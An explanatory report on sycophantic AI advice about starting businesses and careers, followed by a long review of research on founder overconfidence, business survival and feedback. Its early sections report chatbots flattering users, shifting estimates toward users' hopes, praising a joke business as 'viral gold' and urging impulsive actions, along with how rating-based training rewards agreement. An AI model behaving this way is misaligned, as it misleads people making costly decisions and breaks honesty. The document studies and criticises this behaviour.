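# How sycophantic AI feedback may distort entrepreneurial and career decisions

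## What is sycophantic advice, and who asks AI about work?

People now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT whether to start a business, keep funding one, take a job or leave it. For example, a payroll clerk who has spent her evenings building a scheduling app for dog groomers might describe it to a chatbot, mention that she is sick of payroll, and ask whether she should quit and launch it. A frank friend in the trade would ask how many groomers have agreed to pay and how many months of rent she has saved. The chatbot may ask the same questions. It may also tell her that the app fills a real gap in the market and that most people never find the courage she is showing.

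That last answer is sycophantic if the model gives it because she plainly hopes for it, and would have given it for a much weaker app too. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or warranted. Agreement alone isn't sycophantic, since a candid adviser would also endorse a good plan. A sycophantic answer follows the user's leaning. If the same facts came from a clerk who dreaded the launch and wanted permission to stay in payroll, the same model would find reasons to stay. Affirming advice is advice that endorses the user's plan or leaning whatever its merit. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of real conversations by the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a model agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

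LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an ongoing experiment at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, in which Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo divide sycophancy into two parts. Numerical sycophancy shifts the substance of an answer away from the facts and towards what the user already believes. Verbal sycophancy is the flattery, reassurance and tone that make an answer feel good whether or not it is right. Suppose the clerk asks how likely her app is to support her within two years. The model answers 20% when she gives no estimate of her own, and 45% when she first says she would put it at 70%. Most of the 25-point increase is numerical sycophancy, though some of it may be justified, because she knows dog groomers and her confidence might carry a little information. If the model answers 20% both times but opens with praise for her vision, only the wording is sycophantic.

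The verbal part may not do much harm by itself. Raux compares it to a friend's advice, and points out that some people take in a message better when it is delivered kindly. If a warm answer still includes the 20%, the clerk has the number she needs. The numerical part is harder for her to notice, because she never sees the answer she would have got if she hadn't mentioned her hopes.

Much advice about work contains no numbers, so the shift towards the user's belief appears in the choice of arguments. For example, an AI might give a user who wants to launch four reasons to launch and one to wait. For this reason, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured one-sided arguments separately from flattering tone.

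### How training on ratings rewards agreement

Part of the cause is how companies train chatbots. A developer shows people pairs of answers from a base model and asks which they prefer. The developer uses those choices to fit a reward model, a second program that predicts how much people will like a given answer, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the adjustment then amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the idealised case, training multiplies the base model's probability of giving each answer by exp(β × r), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training pressure, and rescales the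 results to add up to one. Suppose the base model endorses a bad plan in half of its answers and warns against it in the other half, and every endorsement earns one point more than every warning. With β at 1, endorsements rise from 50% to 73% of answers. With β at 2 they reach 88%, although the raters' preference is no stronger than before.

The same mathematics shows that agreement grows only where agreeing answers earn more reward than correcting ones. It hardly grows where the base model gives the same answer nearly every time, as it might for a chemical formula. A base model's answers would probably vary more on whether to leave payroll for a grooming app, so ratings that favour agreement could shift them further. This is an inference, because Shapira and colleagues study agreement with false beliefs, and a risky plan is not false in the way a wrong formula is. In their computational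 experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in April 2025, when the product had 500 million weekly users. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two public accounts, OpenAI called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and admitted that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

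In one screenshot from those days, a Reddit user pitched ChatGPT a gag business idea, selling literal "shit on a stick". According to VentureBeat, the model called the idea genius, praised it as "viral gold" and suggested putting $30,000 into it. This is one user's account of one conversation, and the user was presumably joking. Still, the reply was sycophantic in substance as well as tone, because it recommended an investment.

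The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more useful on causes. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Memory, which carries details about a user between conversations, made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The harms OpenAI listed went beyond flattery and included "urging impulsive actions", which would cover telling someone to resign after an afternoon's chat.

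OpenAI's testing missed all this because none of the checks before release measured sycophancy specifically. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the positive results. A trial that measures whether users like a model tends to pass a sycophantic one, because sycophantic answers please users. OpenAI also wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

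A few informal trials suggest that ChatGPT became less predictable after the rollback. In *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You’re Quitting Your Job*, Tangermann describes a Reddit user who proposed a business that would find jars to fit people's spare lids. When the user announced plans to quit work for it, ChatGPT advised against it, and when told that the resignation email had already been sent, it urged the user to ask for the job back. Tangermann's magazine, Futurism, then tested other ideas. ChatGPT warned against a scheme for people to post the coins in their piggy banks to a central pool, because the postage could cost more than the coins were worth. But it was only enthusiastic about a service that peels other people's oranges, and when the tester claimed to have quit a job to do it full-time, it replied "Wow, you went all in — respect!" A handful of trials by a journalist can't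 establish a rate, and newer models have since replaced the one tested, but the trials show that ChatGPT's response to a bad idea could depend heavily on which idea it was.

### How many people ask

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users and that practical guidance is among its leading uses. The figures are much smaller, and more informative, when researchers count only requests for advice.

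Anthropic drew a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier then picked out those in which people asked what they themselves should do, with questions such as "Should I…?", and left out requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations, or 6%, qualified. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about professional and career matters, and 11% about personal finance. Requests for personal guidance about work therefore made up roughly 1.5% of the sample. That figure probably undercounts the conversations that feed into decisions about work, because the definition excludes a would-be founder who asks only for the size of the dog-grooming market. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's users are not representative of the population, and the transcripts don't show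 what anyone did afterwards.

OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. The estimate is based on automatic classification of messages from over 300,000 randomly chosen users on consumer plans, a method described in OpenAI's *Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT*. It includes both people wondering whether to open a salon and salon owners who want help with a leaflet.

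Surveys by Gusto, a US payroll company, come closer to the decision to start a business. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) cites Gusto's finding that 47% of people who founded businesses in 2024 used generative AI, more than double the share in 2023. *2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026) gives the newer figure, that 60% of those who started a business in 2025 used AI to help launch it. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing, so they shouldn't be read as a rise from 47% to 60%. Terrazas describes 60% as double the rate of two years before, which implies about 30% for 2023, whereas the 47% figure implies a 2023 share below 24%.

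Among founders who used AI to launch a business in 2025, three-quarters, or 45% of all new owners, used it to develop business ideas, and about half used it for administrative or legal tasks. Half of new owners reported that AI had made starting significantly faster or cheaper. Only 3% thought they probably would not have started without it. Gusto's *A gender gap is emerging at the frontier of AI-enabled entrepreneurship* (2026) estimates that a similar share amounts to about 174,000 of the more than five million businesses launched that year.

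The 3% could overstate or understate the effect of encouragement. It covers everything AI does for a founder, including paperwork, so encouragement can account for only part of it. But it relies on founders' own guesses about what they would have done without AI, and someone who launched after a chatbot's nudge may well remember the decision as entirely her own. A survey of founders also leaves out anyone who asked AI, got a discouraging answer and stayed in their job.

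Among the new owners that Terrazas surveyed, 71% of Gen Z founders had used AI to launch their businesses, compared with 42% of baby boomers. Fortune (2025) reported a study from Southeastern Oklahoma State University in which about a quarter of Gen Z respondents had followed ChatGPT's career advice and were glad they had, and only 3% of that group had regrets. Having few regrets so early in a career is weak evidence that the advice was good. If AI warned that their dream job offered a poor return on investment, 20% of respondents said they would pursue it anyway, nearly a quarter would reconsider, and 41% did not know.

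A figure for all adults is harder to find. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 20% of US adults have used chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support, but its list of uses does not include career or business advice.

### Overconfidence, odds and decisions

Lu and colleagues reviewed 112 articles on generative AI and its effects on entrepreneurs, and they list heightened overconfidence among the possible downsides. Psychologists use "overconfidence" to mean three different errors.

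Overestimation is believing that one's ability or chance of success is higher than it is. The clerk overestimates if she gives her app a 70% chance when its real chance is 20%.

Overplacement is wrongly believing that one is better than others. If 90 of the 100 founders at a trade fair think their product is among the 50 best there, at least 40 of them are overplacing.

Overprecision is being more certain of a belief than the evidence justifies. A founder is overprecise if she is certain that first-year sales will be between $40,000 and $50,000 when anything from nothing to $100,000 is plausible.

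A person can make one of these errors without the others. A graduate who is certain that no employer will offer her more than $45,000, and then gets an offer of $55,000, was overprecise even though she underestimated herself. Correcting overestimation means lowering the estimate, while correcting overprecision means widening the range around it.

Calling any of these an error requires a standard to compare the belief with. The usual starting point is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among comparable cases. If 40 of the last 100 cafés to open in a town closed within three years, the base rate of closure is 40%, and someone opening a café there should start from that figure, then adjust for her own location and savings. People can disagree about which cases are comparable, such as all cafés or only those with first-time owners, and the choice can change the base rate a lot.

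Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A careers adviser who tells each of 50 clients that they have a 20% chance of promotion this year is well calibrated if about ten of them are promoted. One client's result is weak evidence of calibration, so judging a human or AI adviser's calibration takes a record of many forecasts.

Research on founders often examines two decisions, entry and persistence. Entry is the decision to start a venture, which for the clerk means resigning and launching the app. Persistence is the decision to keep putting money or time into a venture or a career path. The clerk faces it a year later, when 30 groomers have signed up instead of the 300 she expected and she must decide whether to spend another $10,000. A law graduate faces it before a fourth attempt at the bar exam. At entry, an adviser has little to assess beyond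 the founder's description of the plan, but by the time persistence is in question, the adviser can also consider sales figures or exam results if the person asking mentions them.

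## Does overconfidence lead people to start businesses?

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a spring 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. On a scale from 0 to 10 chances in ten, the owners rated the odds that their own business would succeed and the odds for any business like theirs. They gave their own business 8.1 on average and similar businesses 5.9. A third rated their own success as certain, and 81% put it at seven in ten or better, while 39% rated similar businesses that highly.

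Overplacement probably explains much of the gap between the two averages. If these owners were typical of their trades, their average odds should match those of similar businesses, yet 68% rated their own odds above their peers' and only 5% rated them below. Some owners, however, may have overestimated their odds without overplacing themselves. About a tenth answered ten out of ten to both questions, so they thought success was certain both for themselves and for everyone else in their trade.

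Cooper and colleagues found that poorly prepared owners were as confident as well-prepared ones. Nine features that earlier research had linked to success, including college education, supervisory experience and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in how owners rated their own odds.

We can't tell from the survey whether confidence made these people start, because the median owner had already been in business for a year. People often talk up an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call post-decisional bolstering. Someone who gave her café a five in ten chance before she signed the lease might say nine in ten afterwards, and in that case the decision produced the optimism. The survey probably also missed many owners who had given up within a few months.

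### How many new businesses survive

Cooper and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that between 50% and 71% of businesses had closed or changed hands after five years. Recent US closure rates are near the low end of that range. Axios (2025) reported from federal data that 51.6% of businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open in March 2024. Survival was lower in newer data from Florida, where 45.2% of businesses established by March 2021 were still active five years later, according to WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026).

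The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 34.7% of US workplaces that opened in the year to March 2013 were still open ten years later. About a fifth closed in the first year, more than in any later year. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics estimates that 38.4% of businesses started in 2019 survived for five years.

A founder who looks for a base rate can pick the wrong number. Ingham (2026), in *Active business count returns above 2019 level after two years of decline*, reports that 9.4% of UK businesses closed in 2025. At that annual rate, 61% of a group of businesses would be left after five years. But the 9.4% includes firms that have traded for decades, and new firms close at a much higher rate than old ones.

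The American figures also count establishments rather than new ventures. An establishment is usually a single physical location, so a new branch of a coffee chain counts as a birth, as Grimoldby (2026) explains in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*. Federal statisticians date an establishment from the first quarter in which it reports employees, so the payroll clerk who runs her dog-grooming app alone would not appear in the figures until she hired someone.

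Survival is also an imperfect measure of success. The Office for National Statistics counts a business as surviving if it has any turnover or employees at any point in the year, so a consultant who sends one £300 invoice that year counts as surviving. Some closures are good outcomes, because the owner may have sold at a profit, merged with a rival or left for a better job.

Because of this, we can't measure overconfidence by subtracting a survival rate from the owners' 8.1. But if about 52 in 100 businesses last five years, then for the owners to be right that 81 in 100 succeed, at least 29 of the 48 that close must have been successes, even if every survivor was one too. That seems unlikely unless owners meant something modest by success, such as a few good years of working for themselves.

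### The market-entry game

To test whether confidence causes people to enter a market, researchers have to change how confident people feel and hold everything else constant. Camerer and Lovallo did this in the laboratory in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round of their game, players decided simultaneously, without talking, whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of firms. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, with more for higher ranks. Every other entrant lost $10, and players who stayed out neither gained nor lost.

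Call the capacity c and the number of entrants E. If at least c players enter, their combined winnings are:

50 − 10 × (E − c) dollars

In a market with room for four, the entrants' combined winnings fall to zero when nine players enter. If a tenth enters, they lose $10 between them, so people who cared only about their expected winnings should stop entering at about nine.

The experimenters ranked players at random in some rounds and by skill in others, using scores on puzzles or trivia questions that players answered only after making all their entry decisions. The payoffs were the same in both kinds of round, so any difference in entry had to come from how players felt about competing on skill.

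More players entered when skill decided the ranking, and entrants' profits were lower. The effect was much larger in sessions where the experimenters told people before they volunteered that skill at trivia would affect their pay. In those sessions, entrants in skill-based rounds lost money on average.

Camerer and Lovallo also asked players to predict how many others would enter, and the predictions were fairly good. Many players therefore knew that the market would be crowded and the average entrant would lose money, but they entered anyway because they expected to do better than average.

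They called this mistake reference group neglect. Collins writes in *Overconfidence* that the volunteers seemed to forget that the others had also selected themselves and thought they were skilled. For example, the best player in an office can reasonably expect to win the office quiz. At a pub quiz, she will meet the best players from twenty other offices, so her record against her colleagues is a much weaker guide to her chances. The clerk makes the same mistake if she compares her app with what her friends in payroll could build, because her competitors are the people who thought they could build a good grooming app and went ahead.

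This is the best causal evidence that overplacement can lead people to enter a market, but the game was much simpler than starting a business. Players risked $10 a round, and they couldn't study their competitors, test a product or leave the market after a bad start.

### Easy markets, hard markets and honest mistakes

Founders outside the laboratory also seem to think more about themselves than about their competitors. Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What Competition?*, studied founders, professionals who had considered founding a firm and decided against it, and participants in an entry experiment. All three groups explained their choices mainly by their own competence or lack of it, and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition.

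This kind of self-focus doesn't always lead to too many businesses. As Collins describes, the same researchers varied how difficult the industry was and found that too many people entered when it looked easy and too few when it looked hard. At hard tasks, people often overestimate how well they will do, but they overestimate everyone else by even more. Someone who finds medical billing baffling may assume that her rivals understand it, though most are just as confused. Overconfidence should therefore draw too many people into markets that look easy, such as cafés and simple apps, and too few into markets that look hard. AI tools might add to the excess entry, since a chatbot that helps the clerk build her app in a month makes the market look easy to her and to everyone else who has the chatbot, but this is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

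Grieco and Hogarth argue that overconfidence does not explain excess entry. They build on an older finding that people like to bet on uncertain outcomes in areas where they feel competent. A football fan may prefer a bet on a match to a lottery ticket, even if she thinks both have a 50% chance of paying out. On this account, players enter more in skill-based rounds because they enjoy betting on themselves, and they may not overestimate their chances. Their experiment supported this idea, and they concluded that overconfidence as such played no role. However, they also found reference group neglect, so their players did misjudge the competition. The dispute is about how much that misjudgement contributes to entry.

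Ordinary mistakes can also fill a market with too many firms. Artinger and Powell (2016), in *Entrepreneurial Failure*, separate statistical causes of excess entry from psychological ones such as overconfidence. As an example of a statistical cause, suppose that 100 hairdressers are thinking of opening salons in a town that can support five, and that each has a 10% chance of making the wrong decision, whether or not she should open. On average, 4.5 of the five who should open do so, as do 9.5 of the 95 who should not. The town gets 14 salons, even though the hairdressers have no bias towards opening. If the town had room for 95 salons, the same error rate would produce only 86.

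The hairdressers who open by mistake are the ones who happened to overrate their chances, so surveys of owners will find too much optimism even if hairdressers in general are not too optimistic. This could explain some of the optimism that Cooper and colleagues found. But random mistakes don't easily explain why players in the market-entry game enter more when skill counts, and even more when they have volunteered for a test of skill.

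The distinction also affects what good advice would do. If founders are biased, an adviser can help by lowering every founder's estimates. If their mistakes are unbiased, doing so would discourage good founders along with bad ones, and founders instead need better information about their own cases.

*"I Think I Can, I Think I Can"* (Koellinger, Minniti and Schade, 2007) used surveys of the general population in 18 countries and found that the strongest correlate of starting a business was a person's belief that she had the skills, knowledge and ability to do so. This alone doesn't show overconfidence, since a trained chef is more likely than an accountant to believe she can run a restaurant, and she is right. The comparison between countries is more suggestive, because new entrepreneurs had lower approximate survival chances in countries where people reported more of this confidence. But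 18 countries is a small sample, and countries differ in many other ways that affect survival, such as bankruptcy law and the cost of registering a firm.

Of the three kinds of overconfidence, overplacement has the best evidence of leading people to start businesses, mostly in markets that look easy. Overestimation is common among owners, but some of it probably develops after they decide to start. None of these studies isolated the effect of overprecision. It may affect how people prepare more than whether they start, since an owner who is certain of her sales forecast has little reason to keep spare cash.

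### What founders earn

If people start businesses by mistake, we might expect them to earn less than they would have as employees. *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?* (Hamilton, 2000) compared self-employed American men in the 1980s with similar men in paid jobs. After ten years in business, the median man earned about 35% less than he could have expected from a job held for the same time. A small number earned much more, so the median describes the typical founder better than the average does.

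In *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen (2002) estimated that investments in private businesses had returned no more on average than the public stock market. This is surprising because owners take far more risk, and investors normally want a higher return for that. Households with money in private firms typically kept more than 70% of it in a single company that they helped to run. However, Kartashova (2014) extended the analysis with later data and found that private businesses out-earned public shares between 1999 and 2007, which weakens the puzzle.

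Low returns might come from overconfidence, but founders might also knowingly accept them in exchange for something they want. Many people like being their own boss. A graphic designer who would happily give up $15,000 a year to choose her clients and hours has not made a mistake if she earns $15,000 less.

Other founders may be hoping for a rare large gain. Suppose that 95 of every 100 founders earn $35,000 a year and five earn $400,000. The typical founder earns 30% less than an employee on $50,000, but the average founder earns $53,250. Someone who likes long shots could reasonably start a business knowing those odds.

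Both explanations can account for why someone would accept poor odds, but not for why she would describe those odds as good. The designer who knowingly gives up income for freedom should predict a low income, and the founder who likes long shots should say that her chance is one in twenty. But the owners in the 1985 survey rated their chances at 8.1 out of ten. Some of them may have counted independence as success, which would make their answers more sensible, but the survey had no question about what they meant by success.

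### Entry as an experiment

*Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (Manso, 2016) argues that these comparisons mismeasure founders' earnings, because founders can try a business, learn whether it works, and go back to a job if it doesn't. A survey that compares this year's founders with this year's employees includes many founders who will soon quit, and it misses what they earn afterwards. Manso used data that followed the same Americans for decades, and found that people who tried self-employment did not earn less over their working lives than comparable people who stayed in jobs.

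The clerk's decision shows how much being able to quit is worth. Suppose she earns $50,000 a year in payroll, or $500,000 over ten years. The app would pay her $20,000 in its first year. After that, there is a 20% chance that it pays $100,000 a year for the remaining nine years, for a ten-year total of $920,000. Otherwise, it continues to pay $20,000 a year for as long as she runs it. She will learn which outcome to expect from the first year's sales, and she can always return to payroll at her old salary.

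| When she gives up on a failing app | Ten-year income if it fails | Expected ten-year income at a 20% chance of success | Chance of success needed to match payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $470,000 | $560,000 | 7% |
| After 4 years | $380,000 | $488,000 | 22% |
| Never | $200,000 | $344,000 | 42% |

Launching with a 20% chance of success is a good bet if she stops promptly when sales are poor, but a bad one if she spends three more years on a failing app.

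The table also shows when overestimation does harm. Suppose she believes her chance is 70% when it is really 20%. If she will stop after a year, the error doesn't change what she should do, because launching is the right choice at either figure. If she will hold on for four years, the error leads her to launch when she should have stayed in payroll. A person who believes her chance is 70% is also probably slower to accept that the app has failed.

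In some ways, these numbers make the launch look better than it is. They leave out any savings she spends, and an employer may not take her back on the same terms. If she could only return at $45,000, the expected income from a one-year trial would fall to $524,000, which is still more than she would expect to earn by staying in payroll. But a clerk who had borrowed against her house, or whose family depended on her health insurance, couldn't treat the year as a low-risk experiment.

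Manso's argument doesn't explain all of the low earnings, either. Hamilton's 35% gap applies to men who had been in business for ten years, which is too long to be a quick trial. Some of those men probably valued their independence, some may have understated their income, and others may have stayed in business too long. Earnings data alone can't distinguish these groups, so low returns are weak evidence that starting was a mistake. They may be more useful for studying when people decide to stop.

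### Can overconfident founders benefit everyone else?

Other people may gain from a founder's attempt even when she would have done better to stay in her job. Bernardo and Welch's *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (2001) presents a mathematical model in which overconfident people help a group by not following the crowd.

Suppose several bakers decide, one after another, whether a neighbourhood could support a bakery. Each has a private hint, perhaps from talking to local shopkeepers, that is right more often than not. Each can see what the earlier bakers did but not what they had heard. The first two get discouraging hints and stay away. The third gets an encouraging hint, but the two refusals outweigh it, so she stays away too. The fourth is in the same position and stays away whatever her hint. From the third baker on, nobody's choice reveals anything about her hint,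 so a good site could stay empty however many bakers look at it.

An overconfident third baker would trust her own hint and open, and later bakers would then learn that her hint was encouraging. She would be wrong more often than if she had followed the crowd and would bear the resulting losses, while everyone else would gain the information without sharing those losses. In the model, a group therefore does best with some overconfident members but not too many. The right number depends on the size of the group, how overconfident those members are and how accurate the private hints are.

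Bernardo and Welch's argument is theoretical, so we can't tell from it whether real economies have too few overconfident founders or too many. It is also a poor defence of an adviser who encourages everybody. The third baker's decision is useful to others because she would have stayed away if her hint had been discouraging. If a chatbot persuades bakers to open regardless of what they have heard, others can no longer infer what an owner knew from her decision to open. They could still learn something from whether the bakery survives, but the owner would have to risk her savings for them to find out.

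## What does criticism do to a venture?

A chatbot's affirming advice does most of its harm when candid criticism would have changed the founder's mind. Researchers have tracked what several groups of founders did after receiving unflattering opinions of their plans.

### The Canadian inventors' programme

The Inventor's Assistance Program opened at the University of Waterloo in Ontario in 1976. A paper from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes it as Canada's first professional service of its kind. Inventors paid a fee, about US$185 in 1995, and sent in a questionnaire with any sketches, test reports or patent applications. An analyst, typically an engineer, spent five to seven hours on the idea, rated it on 37 features such as development risk and likely profit, and agreed on an overall grade with colleagues. Analysts avoided personal contact with inventors,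 so they had little chance to notice how much an inventor wanted approval.

Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, followed up 559 ideas that the programme had graded between 1989 and 1993. They counted an idea as a success if the inventor ever made a sale. Because that is a low bar, the last column of the table also gives the median return on products that reached the market, taken from Åstebro's *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003).

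| Grade | Advice | Ideas | Share that reached the market | Median return of those that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Develop it | 28 | 71% | +26% (A and B together) |
| B | May go ahead, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | +26% (A and B together) |
| C | Go ahead, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% | −13.2% |
| D | Doubtful, so don't develop it further | 341 | 4% | −28.5% |
| E | Stop | 70 | 1% | Not applicable |

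The programme gave a D or an E to 411 of these ideas (73%). Of those, 15 reached the market, compared with 45 of the 148 that got a better grade. The analysts therefore had good discrimination, which is the ability to give good plans higher probabilities than bad ones.

The analysts' calibration was worse. They gave grades rather than percentages, so Åstebro and Koehler used a statistical model of the grading to estimate the chance of success their judgements implied. Ideas reached the market less often than the judgements implied, and the gap was widest for the ideas the analysts liked best. On this measure, the service was too optimistic even though it told nearly three-quarters of its clients to stop. The result depends on treating any grade of C or better as a forecast that the product would sell, which the analysts might have disputed. A plausible reason for the error is that analysts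 compared each idea with a few similar ones from their files and, until 1997, had no figures on how often ideas in general succeeded.

The grades were less useful in later years. Of the 465 ideas that the programme graded between 1994 and 2001, 40 reached the market, and the published percentages imply that 26 of those 40 had received a D, which meant that the inventor was advised to give up.

Bad grades might also have caused some of the failures they predicted, because an inventor who gives up on a good idea never sells it. Åstebro and Koehler cite a separate analysis that found this effect was small and that inventors' efforts depended mostly on the quality of their ideas.

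### Inventors who carried on

*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) found that 29% of inventors kept spending money after being advised to stop, and 51% kept spending time. Some of those who stopped would probably have given up anyway, so we can't attribute every decision to stop to the advice.

Inventors who kept working after a D or an E rarely profited. The 411 inventors with those grades brought 15 products to market. If about half of the inventors kept working, the success rate among those who persisted was about 7%. Even the D-rated inventions that reached the market typically lost money.

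Åstebro found that 7% to 9% of 1,091 inventions of all grades reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, but six returned more than 1,400%. Thanks to a few winners like these, someone who had invested in every invention would have earned 11.4% a year, more than a risk-free investment paid but less than the long-run return on other high-risk investments. An inventor can't spread her savings across a thousand inventions, so her result would probably be much worse than the average.

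Optimism and past spending were both associated with persistence. After the advice to stop, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, or about $8,000 for every $3,000 a pessimist spent. Inventors who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza attribute this to the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to let unrecoverable spending influence decisions about spending more. The pattern could also arise without bias, since a wealthy inventor can afford to spend more both before and after the advice, and someone with a nearly finished prototype may sensibly pay to complete it.

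Inventors were more overconfident than the general population, but overconfidence in their own judgement did not affect whether they persisted. *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* (Adomdza, 2004) also found no effect from overconfidence, but found that optimism and an illusion of control did affect persistence. People with an illusion of control think they can influence outcomes they mostly can't control. For example, an inventor might believe that hard work will make up for a market that doesn't exist. The paper also found that the more time people had spent on an invention, the more likely they were to discount the advice.

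### Learning one's rank in a competition

The inventors' programme gave everyone a verdict, so it can't show what the same people would have done without one. Competitions for new ventures offer a better comparison, because only some tell losing founders how the judges ranked them. In *Learning from Feedback*, Howell studied 87 such competitions, 34 of which privately told founders their rank.

Howell compared how much more often low-ranked losers abandoned their ventures than high-ranked losers did, in competitions that revealed ranks and in competitions that kept them secret. A comparison within one competition would not isolate the effect of bad news, because weak ventures are more likely to fail whether or not their founders know the ranking. Suppose that when ranks are secret, 40% of high-ranked losers and 50% of low-ranked losers abandon their ventures. That gap of 10 percentage points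 reflects how good the ventures were. If the gap is 16 points when ranks are revealed, the extra 6 points come from founders learning where they stood.

In Howell's data, this negative feedback increased abandonment by about 13% proportionally. If 50 of every 100 low-ranked losers would have given up anyway, 56 or 57 would give up after learning their rank. Founders reacted quickly, and more strongly when the ranking was more precise. The effect was smaller for mature ventures and risky ones.

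It can make sense for founders of risky ventures to react less to criticism. A founder with a small chance of a very large gain may want more evidence before she gives up, as long as she loses little by waiting. In a working-paper version, Howell concluded that founders treat their ventures as options they can drop later, and that they update their beliefs sensibly when they get new information.

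The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Howell's 2017 draft of *Learning from Feedback*, which used 96 competitions, estimated an increase of 26%, twice the later figure. The comparison also assumes that competitions that reveal ranks would have had the same gap as those that don't if they had kept ranks private. And the gap could have widened partly because learning their ranks encouraged high-ranked losers.

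### Classmates and accelerators

Founders also hear criticism from people they know. Harvard Business School divides its first-year students into sections of about 90, who take all their classes together for nine months, according to DBusiness' *The Good and the Bad of Flocking Together*. Students don't choose their section, so some have many former entrepreneurs as classmates and others have few. Lerner and Malmendier (2013), in *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends*, used these differences to study how entrepreneurial classmates affect a student's own plans.

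Students who had more former entrepreneurs in their class section were less likely to start a business after graduating. The whole decrease came from unsuccessful ventures. The number of successful founders did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

This pattern suggests that former entrepreneurs helped their classmates recognise bad plans. If they had simply put everyone off with stories of 80-hour weeks, successful ventures should have become rarer too. Sections with few former entrepreneurs also differed much more from one another in how many unsuccessful founders they produced. This fits the same explanation, because in those sections it is partly luck whether anyone can spot the flaw in a classmate's plan. However, the study infers these conversations from what students did later. Successful ventures are also rare enough that the study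 might have missed a modest fall in their number.

Accelerators are programmes that give young companies money, introductions to investors and a few months of intensive advice. *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* (Yu, 2020) compared about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with 900 similar companies that had not attended one. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money.

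By the usual measure of survival, these accelerators did badly. Yu argues that they helped founders and investors, because founders learned sooner how likely they were to succeed, and those with poor prospects stopped before spending more money. The payroll clerk benefits in the same way from giving up on a failing app after one year instead of four. The evidence is weaker than Lerner and Malmendier's, though, because accelerators choose their companies and companies choose to apply. Matching two groups on age and industry doesn't ensure that their ideas are equally good.

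### Teaching founders to test their ideas

A founder can also learn to criticise her own plan. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomised trials of this, two in Milan, one in Turin and one in London, with 759 firms in total. The first Milan trial, with 116 founders, had already appeared in a separate 2020 paper.

Firms in the treatment and control groups attended the same number of training sessions with the same instructors. Both learned to map out a business model, interview customers and run surveys and experiments, and both received honest feedback on their work. The treatment group also learned to use these tools as a scientist would. Its founders had to write down a theory of why customers would value the product, derive falsifiable hypotheses, test them and revise their beliefs.

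One founder in the London trial sold consumer electronics. He theorized that most customers don't understand technical specifications and only want to solve a particular problem. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as the solution for specific devices and kept the ordinary descriptions for the rest. The cards advertised this way sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

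Most tests give less favorable results for the founder's idea. In the months the researchers followed them, 34% of all the firms ended their projects. The training made founders 9.8 percentage points more likely to do so, which implies a rate of roughly 39% in the treatment group and 29% in the control group. The estimated effect was positive in all four trials, although in the first it was small and could easily have been due to chance. Trained founders also stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average.

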